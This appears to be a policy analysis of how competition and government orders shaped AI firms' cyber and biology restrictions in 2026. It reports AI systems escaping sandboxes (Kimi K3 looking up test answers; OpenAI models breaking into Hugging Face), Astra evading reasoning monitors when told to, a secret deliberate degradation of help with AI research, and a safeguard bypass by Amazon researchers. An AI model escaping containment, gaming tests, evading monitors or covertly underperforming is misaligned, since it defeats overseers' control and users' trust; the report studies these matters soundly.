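K3.1 Pro became the leading open model despite the cuts. On 3 December 2026 it scored 337 on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, at 323. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). K3.1 Pro's developer thus kept its lead in a crowded market after adopting a restriction that its closest rivals were not known to share. This is only weak evidence against the view that competition always removes restrictions, because few customers would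 notice a small drop in the ability to write attack code.

Moonshot also had reasons to look responsible. In July, the White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August, K3 had escaped from a closed test environment to look up the answers to a test. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the announcement with growing fears of AI-powered hacking. A small voluntary cut in hacking ability could also help protect Moonshot if regulators anywhere are considering limits on open models.

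### How far open models trail

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models vary with the method. For each open model's release, Raschka counts the days since a public closed model first reached the same score. The lag was 64 days for K3.1 Pro and had been 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

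The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. One index that Mozilla uses also scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, with fallback switched on. Restrictions can lower a product's score below what the underlying model would get, which makes open models seem closer than they are.

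A comparison of hacking ability is more useful for judging restrictions than an overall score. The table compares Kimi K3, the best open model in the July 2026 tests, with the leading US models. The figures come from UK AISI and CAISI, except for the US models' score on ExploitBench, which comes from The Decoder. ExploitBench tests the ability to write attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
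|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks that ended in full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | up to 7 of 10 |

The testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards, so the last column shows abilities that ordinary customers could not freely use. Removing K3's refusals would not have given it those abilities, because it had not refused the tasks. In July 2026, at least, the sellers' restrictions were withholding abilities that uncensored open models could not provide.

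That advantage may not last long. K3.1 Pro came out three months later and solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 on Moonshot's test. The result shows how quickly an open developer can improve, but not how much of the July gap remains, because the test differs from ExploitBench.

### What a delay is worth

If open models catch up within months, restrictions on closed models mostly provide a delay. How much the delay helps depends on how people use it. Suppose defenders with early access to a powerful model find and fix 15% of the remaining flaws in important software each month, a rate invented for illustration. If attackers get a similar model after two months, 72% of the original flaws remain. The share falls to 52% after four months and 23% after nine. If the defenders do nothing, every flaw remains and the restriction only postpones the damage.

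A delay probably helps less in biology than in software. A software company can release a fix within days, but developing and producing a vaccine can take much longer, and software updates don't make instructions for creating a pathogen obsolete. Limits on closed models therefore protect people for long only if open-weight developers also leave the dangerous knowledge out. A single capable open model that contains it would undo much of their effort.

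Practical obstacles add some protection. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and K3.1 Pro is built on it, so ordinary computers cannot run either. But smaller models are catching up. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, runs on two Mac Studios, according to *Edition 15* (Patience, 2026), so a small business could afford to run it. Services such as Abliteration's spare customers even that expense. Governments can regulate the companies that run these services, and victims can sue them, whereas a person who runs an altered model at home is almost impossible to supervise.

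The claim that closed sellers' restrictions are pointless is most convincing for things open models already do well, such as writing explicit stories or simple attack code, because someone ChatGPT refuses can get those elsewhere the same day. The claim is wrong for abilities that only the newest closed models have, which are the ones most likely to enable new kinds of harm.

Open models can also press closed sellers to loosen restrictions without taking many of their customers. Patience argues that open models hold down the prices of closed ones in this way, because buyers can always threaten to switch. A security firm tired of false positives can make the same threat. Sellers should feel this pressure most where open models are a good substitute, which is also where their restrictions prevent the least harm. But they still have reason to keep some of those restrictions. Families sue the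 company whose chatbot their child was using, and a jury is unlikely to excuse that company because an uncensored model would have said the same thing.

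## Cyber and biology restrictions under pressure in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. Over the next five months, Anthropic and its closest rival, OpenAI, had to decide how much of their models' hacking and biology skills to make available to ordinary customers. Meanwhile they faced a close competitor, angry users, a bypass and a government order, sometimes within days of one another.

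### Two companies withhold similar models

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was much more capable than the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. About 40 organisations got access, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, a partnership for defending important software. In an announcement quoted in Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, Anthropic ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview but said it hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once it had better safeguards. It planned to test those safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

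OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos to selected users. On 30 April he confirmed that OpenAI would also restrict its competing model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to AIChief's *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*. OpenAI would offer it only to "critical cyber defenders", who had to describe their credentials and how they planned to use it.

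Anthropic expected its competitors to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability. OpenAI came close in about one month, and its GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on some hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

In the two-firm game, this was OpenAI's chance to take the customers Anthropic refused to serve. Altman had criticised the restriction in public, but OpenAI adopted a similar one anyway, which counts against the idea that a restriction lasts only until a rival has a comparable product. The decision may have had little to do with Anthropic, because OpenAI had been adding cyber safeguards to each new model since February. Trusted access also let both companies earn money from the capability they were restricting.

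### Fable 5's wide safety margin

On 9 June, less than three months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners, but different safeguards. At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 handled it instead. Another classifier checks for distillation, meaning attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers.

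Anthropic said that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. In its tests of offensive hacking, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody tried to evade them.

Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it had more confidence in its safeguards. It had some grounds for this confidence. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Outside testers, who were offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, spent more than 1,000 hours looking and found none. However, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one during a brief test.

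Commercial pressure may also have affected the launch date. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had caught up much sooner than Anthropic expected, and that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

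If competition did hurry the launch, it made the first version stricter, because Anthropic did not wait for more precise classifiers. The day after the launch, a journalist triggered fallback by asking "What is protein?", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic soon fixed that case.

Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks, including traffic from businesses whose conversations it had not previously stored. Microsoft restricted its internal use of the model because of this rule, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". The size of those costs is unknown, but Anthropic knowingly gave up some business to support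 a safeguard.

### A hidden limit on AI research

The angriest complaints concerned a restriction that affected very few requests. In Fable 5's 319-page system card, the safety document released with the model, Anthropic disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with building the most advanced language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model across many computers. Users would not know when this happened. The methods Anthropic listed were changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

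Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. In its revised system card, the company justifies technical enforcement by saying it worries that other developers will build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. That worry may be sincere, but the limit also hinders Anthropic's competitors. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work without being told.

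Late the next day, Anthropic gave in and stopped hiding the restriction. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Requests that trigger the limit now fall back visibly to an Opus model, but Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that the underlying restriction remains. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the developer Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

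The number of people affected helps explain why Anthropic dropped the secrecy but kept the limit. The limit applied to about one request in 3,300, but the secrecy affected everyone, because any user who received a poor answer could wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it on purpose. Making the limit visible removed that doubt, with little downside for Anthropic.

The change may have made the limit harder to enforce. With a visible fallback, people trying to build a rival model can see when the classifier has flagged their request, so they can reword it and try again. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it adapted its classifiers to new threats.

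This was market pressure, but it did not depend on rivals offering anything. Anthropic had recently filed to sell shares, and the critics included researchers, developers and former employees whose opinions could affect its reputation. The lost sales from 0.03% of traffic would hardly have mattered by comparison.

### Amazon's bypass and the export controls

Amazon sells Claude through its cloud service and develops its own AI models. Its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call Amazon had scheduled about something else.

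Executives from other technology companies also raised concerns, and Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to The Decoder. Companies that sell competing models could benefit from the suspension of Fable 5, but that alone is poor evidence of their motives for complaining. It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the White House's request, as Fortune (2026) reported.

On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company suspended both models for everyone that day.

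Anthropic then tested whether the bypass had given users anything they could not get elsewhere. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the one exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given users access only to routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked as part of its safety margin.

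Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. She argued in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that defenders need this kind of help. Officials could still reasonably worry, because a safeguard had failed and nobody could be sure that the first examples were the worst the bypass would allow.

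The response to a jailbreak does not seem to have depended on how serious it was. Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Amazon found a much narrower bypass, its chief executive told the White House, and three days after the launch the product was no longer available.

Other motives may have contributed. Fortune reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access, and Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* mentions reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the Trump administration. While Anthropic's models were still under the order, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, and the government did not publicly object. The new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Both companies offered these models only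 to vetted users, so public availability cannot fully explain why the government treated them differently.

Within days, OpenAI faced government pressure too. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to delay wider access. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

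To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but produces more false positives. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

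By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier adds very little protection against this bypass. It sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws. The change therefore mainly reassured the government, while customers got more interruptions. It may still have been worthwhile for Anthropic, which could not sell the model until the government lifted the controls.

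Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to tell them about significant jailbreaks. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a "fragile truce". One person familiar with the matter described the order to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". If other companies see it that way, they have reason to restrict their models before anyone orders them to.

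### How serious is a jailbreak?

The June dispute was partly about how to measure the severity of a jailbreak. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale it had developed with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each step is supposed to be several times as serious as the last. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and combine the scores.

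| Question | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it add to the attacker's existing tools? | Weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and tasks |
| How hard is it to turn into a working attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
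| How easily can an attacker find it? | It takes specialist work or remains confidential | It is already public |

If a jailbreak adds nothing to the attacker's existing tools, it scores 0 overall and the assessment stops. Otherwise, assessors can raise the combined score if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

If Anthropic's tests of the Amazon bypass were right, the bypass would score 0, the least serious category. Anthropic helped write the scale just after it lost its best product for more than two weeks because of that bypass. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but it is a good reason to let outsiders do the scoring.

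Competitors can also affect a company's restrictions through the first question, without taking any of its customers. Anthropic illustrates the question with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had helped a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

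Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable 5's classifiers. It tries to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. If those models can easily find a flaw, Anthropic considers a request to find it low-risk and would generally prefer to allow it. So when a rival releases a better model, Anthropic has a reason to narrow its restriction, even if no customer has complained or left.

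The rule makes sense for finding flaws, because defenders need to know what to fix and attackers have other tools. But it also lets the least cautious capable developer help set the limit for everyone. If an open-weight model becomes able to find a new class of flaws, Anthropic would have a reason to let Fable 5 find them too. Anthropic would still have a reason to block Fable 5 from automatically writing exploits for those flaws, since it already prohibits this even for many flaws that are public.

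### Biology after the complaints

The biology restrictions put Anthropic under a different kind of commercial pressure, because the withheld ability was valuable to legitimate customers. Anthropic's protein designers completed parts of their work about ten times as fast with Mythos 5. In one study, the model produced strong drug design candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. Yet Fable 5 sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

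Anthropic was worried about experts as well as amateurs asking for recipes. In the system card, it judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded expert team trying to develop a new biological weapon. It concluded that the model still fell short of its threshold for replacing scarce world-class experts, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

Such work can look like ordinary medical research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks questions about toxins would hinder similar research, but one that allows them could help someone looking for a poison.

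The August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, which mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Dual-use research stayed blocked, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It directed professionals to trusted access. A company guided only by revenue might have started with drug companies, which could pay far more than someone asking about a blood test.

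The update took about two months because Anthropic had to retrain the classifier to reduce false positives. The change to the hidden limit took a day or so, since Anthropic only had to end a policy of secrecy.

Blocked requests had also become less of a problem for customers by August because these requests now went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A better fallback model gives customers less to gain by switching to a rival, even if the restriction stays the same. It also matters more to safety, because it receives the requests that look dangerous.

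### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had reached this conclusion the night before and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is critical if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack against such targets.

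By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was its first model to meet this definition. In tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

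Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers' success rate against the finished product could be lower than the remaining 8.5%, because they also face separate classifiers, or higher, because they can try methods outside the company's fixed test set. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

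OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted users. The company warned that the public version would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, because its monitors might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* points out that the limits would also prevent some businesses and public agencies from fixing their own security weaknesses.

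One part of this protection may be less reliable than it was for the previous model. OpenAI monitors Astra's written reasoning for signs that it is about to do something unauthorised. In testing, Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and could sometimes evade the monitors when told to, though OpenAI also found it less likely to break security rules. A restriction can therefore weaken as models improve, even if the seller never loosens it.

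OpenAI delayed Astra and added safeguards that it expected to annoy customers, despite competition from Anthropic. Anthropic's Fable 5 had been back on sale since July, and each week of delay was another week in which it did not face a new OpenAI model. But OpenAI had reasons for caution. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an earlier security test, and the government had delayed GPT-5.6 two months before.

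### Market pressure and government pressure

Anthropic changed two restrictions on Fable 5 in the same summer, which allows a comparison of government and customer pressure. Customers complained about false positives in both cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic made the cybersecurity classifier stricter and accepted more false positives after the government had suspended the product. It allowed more harmless questions in biology, where no such order was in force. This suggests that government pressure outweighed customers' complaints about cybersecurity. The comparison is imperfect because the biology classifier started out much broader and so had more room to become narrower.

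Government orders cannot explain all of the companies' caution, since Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld their best hacking models in April, before the June order. The threat of intervention may already have mattered, because Anthropic was working closely with officials that spring on a new executive order about advanced AI. But both companies also had reason to fear damage to their reputations if a customer used one of their models in a major attack.

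Market pressure had a clearer effect on the details of the restrictions. Users got Anthropic to reveal when it was limiting help with AI research, and their complaints probably added to the pressure to fix crude biology blocks. In both cases, Anthropic still withheld from the public the ability it had originally set out to restrict. The main commercial push to loosen the core restrictions may have come earlier, when Anthropic chose to release a public version of a Mythos-class model at all.

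The companies kept these restrictions when they launched competing models within days of each other. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, two days before Astra came out. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, Fable 5.1 still declined high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passed them to Opus models, while vetted users could get more help from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since released another version, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* promotes the model for coding, finance and science. A company can compete in these large markets without selling hacking help to everyone.

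## Do published safety commitments hold when rivals are close?

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the highest danger level in its safety framework, a level it had defined before the model existed. Companies write such rules in advance partly to bind themselves, because they are most tempted to avoid delay when a competitor is about to launch something similar. But a company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026, giving competition as a reason.

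### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), a research organisation in London.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, spelled out how this would work. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. A model past that threshold needed strong protection against misuse and against theft of its weights. If Anthropic could not provide this at once, it had several options:

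- It could use a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or sending requests on a dangerous subject to a weaker model.
- If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was theft, delete the weights.
- It would not train equally capable or stronger models in the meantime. "We will pause training", it wrote, until the protection against theft was in place.

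This promise was narrower than it sounds. Anthropic could resume training once it had protected the weights, even if its safeguards against misuse weren't ready. It also expected to withdraw models only rarely, and promised to choose whichever adequate substitute changed customers' experience least. The fallback system in Claude Fable 5 resembles one of these substitutes.

The policy also had an exception for when rivals were careless, and that exception had grown since 2023. The table combines Anthropic's policies with the history in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025).

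| Version | When a rival's conduct could release Anthropic from its promise |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world |
| February 2026 | Whenever Anthropic is not clearly ahead, unless it has strong evidence that all its close rivals are careful |

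To use the exception in the middle version, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it made the main promise itself depend on what its rivals do, so it no longer needs an exception.

### The new conditions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

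Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which it defines roughly as those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

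Neither promise applies when competition is likely to be fiercest. Suppose Anthropic and three rivals are all close to a highly capable model, and only two of the rivals are careful. Anthropic has made no promise to delay in this case, because it isn't clearly ahead and its rivals aren't all careful. The same is true if all three rivals are careful but Anthropic lacks strong evidence of it. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting that evidence for each rival, it would get it for all three only about half the time.

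A company's lead can also be hard to judge. OpenAI came close to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview much sooner than Anthropic had expected. A delay that depends on a lead could therefore end much earlier than planned.

The second promise fits the stag hunt, a game in which each company prefers to keep a limit as long as the others do. If several companies made the same promise and could check on one another, it might hold for a long time. But if each company waits for proof that the others are careful, none has to be the first to act carefully.

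Whatever rivals do, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers at least as robust as its first generation. It also promised a public risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. In effect, Anthropic replaced a firm promise about future models with more openness about current ones, a change that customers would not have noticed in February.

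### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's policy change is some of the best evidence for the view that competition removes voluntary restrictions, because a company rarely admits that it is weakening a promise because of its rivals. Anthropic expected the pressure and amended its policy before the promise hurt its business, not in response to a particular launch.

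In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that could apply even to a company without rivals. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The government had done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the safeguards planned for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A report from RAND, a think tank, describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

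Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Admitting the problem was more honest, but the argument that the safeguards were impossible still depends partly on competition. A company with no rivals could wait until the security it needed existed, whereas Anthropic would lose its place among the leaders if it waited.

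Max Tegmark, the campaigner who accused AI companies of succumbing to their incentives, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic does say that its policy helped to inform early AI laws, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. If so, competitors can copy restraint, but they may also copy exceptions, since both companies added clauses about rivals within about six months of Anthropic widening its own in October 2024.

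Frameworks can also weaken for reasons unrelated to rivals. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic decided that its standard for protecting model weights did not have to cover theft by employees with regular access to them. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company argued that a jailbreak was a likelier route to mass misuse than theft by an insider. That is plausible, but a company about to miss its own standard would also have had a reason to change it.

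Anthropic has since restored some of the language about caution. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which Anthropic (2026) described as a minor update. In the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises did not cover. This wording makes a pause easier to defend inside the company, but Anthropic could still decide against one without breaking its word.

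### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no exception for what competitors did. The company added one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April. It applies if another leading developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" ability in a dangerous field without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then require weaker safeguards of its own models in that field, but only if it meets five conditions, which Williams and colleagues quote in full:

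- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
- It shares information to support that claim.

The clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2025 exception. Anthropic could have used its exception when a rival was only about to pass a threshold, and it had not promised to stay more careful than that rival. The requirement to announce the change also matters because the company would have to defend it to journalists, regulators and its own staff.

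The clause is weak because OpenAI itself confirms and judges whether its conditions are met. It also requires OpenAI only to stay ahead of the other developer, so OpenAI could weaken its safeguards whenever a rival weakens its own. If a rival's safeguards fell from 60 to 30 on some scale, OpenAI could go down to 31. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its public accounts of Astra in August and September 2026, although competition was close.

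### The argument from marginal risk

Both exceptions rest on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a product adds beyond what is already available elsewhere. If a terrorist can get help from one company's model, another company that refuses the same help may annoy its own customers without making anyone safer.

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, partly because the total risk from a model is so hard to estimate. But they object to using competitors as the baseline, pointing out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. At least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 used this baseline, explicitly or implicitly.

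The comparison is difficult. A company has to work out what a rival's model can do, how good the rival's safeguards are, and what would happen if the company weakened its own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it could not say for certain whether its own model had crossed a danger threshold. Rivals' safeguards are even harder to judge because companies keep some of them secret. For example, a competitor that tested Claude Opus 5 without Anthropic's separate classifier would think Anthropic much more careless than it is.

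These mistakes are unlikely to cancel out. A company that wants to launch soon benefits from concluding that its rival is careless, so it has little reason to check whether it has overlooked any of the rival's safeguards.

Even a correct comparison may not justify weaker safeguards. It does so only if a terrorist knows about the permissive model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. An attacker may simply use the most famous chatbot, so weakening its limits could help people who would never have found the permissive one.

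The argument that a company's caution is pointless when a rival is careless mostly fails for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. Suppose a careless company has 10 million users and its chatbot seriously harms one in 100,000 of them a year, or 100 people. A careful company has 200 million users and harms one in a million, or 200 people. If the careful company adopts its rival's standards, it will harm 2,000 people a year, and the total for both companies will rise from 300 to 2,100. It can prevent those 1,800 extra injuries by keeping its own standards, even if its rival stays careless. The risk of losing control of a model also grows with each risky model. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second, equally risky model raises the chance that at least one escapes to almost 2%.

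Small cuts can also add up. Suppose six companies take turns weakening a safeguard, and each time the total risk rises by 5%, which each company considers too little to matter. After three rounds, the risk will have more than doubled. Or one company could drop a safeguard completely and release all the others from their promises at once, in which case the least responsible company would set the standard for the industry.

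Williams and colleagues also object that legal liability gives companies a selfish reason for caution. A company that introduces a safeguard because it recognises a danger, then removes it because a rival did, would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen the harm. Blaming other companies may not help either. Courts in some places hold every asbestos company that exposed a worker liable, even if exposure from any two of them would have been enough to cause the disease. In the two-firm game, this liability raises the expected cost of dropping a limit, even for a company that only follows its rival.

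The marginal-risk argument seems fairly strong for information that many tools already provide. Anthropic uses it to decide which software flaws Fable 5 may look for. The argument is much weaker for accidents, and for any danger so serious that misjudging a rival would be unacceptable.

### OpenAI's pause in summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its models had escaped from a sandbox during a hacking test called ExploitGym and broken into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

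OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a longer pause for the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new security rules in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

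The company also greatly expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they should stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing that the monitored work uses. The pause ended within weeks, but the monitoring still takes this extra computing, which a rival without it could use to improve its models.

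OpenAI announced this on 18 August, at a bad time commercially. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If competition simply removed restrictions, OpenAI would have kept training, because its closest rival had just said it saw no need to stop.

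Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety, and that an internal policy document committed it to pausing once a model reached the critical threshold. On this account, the commitment held. But in September OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, so it might have paused even without the written commitment. A break-in at another company is also the kind of visible, traceable harm that gives a seller reason to be careful.

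The risk of losing staff may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior people had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

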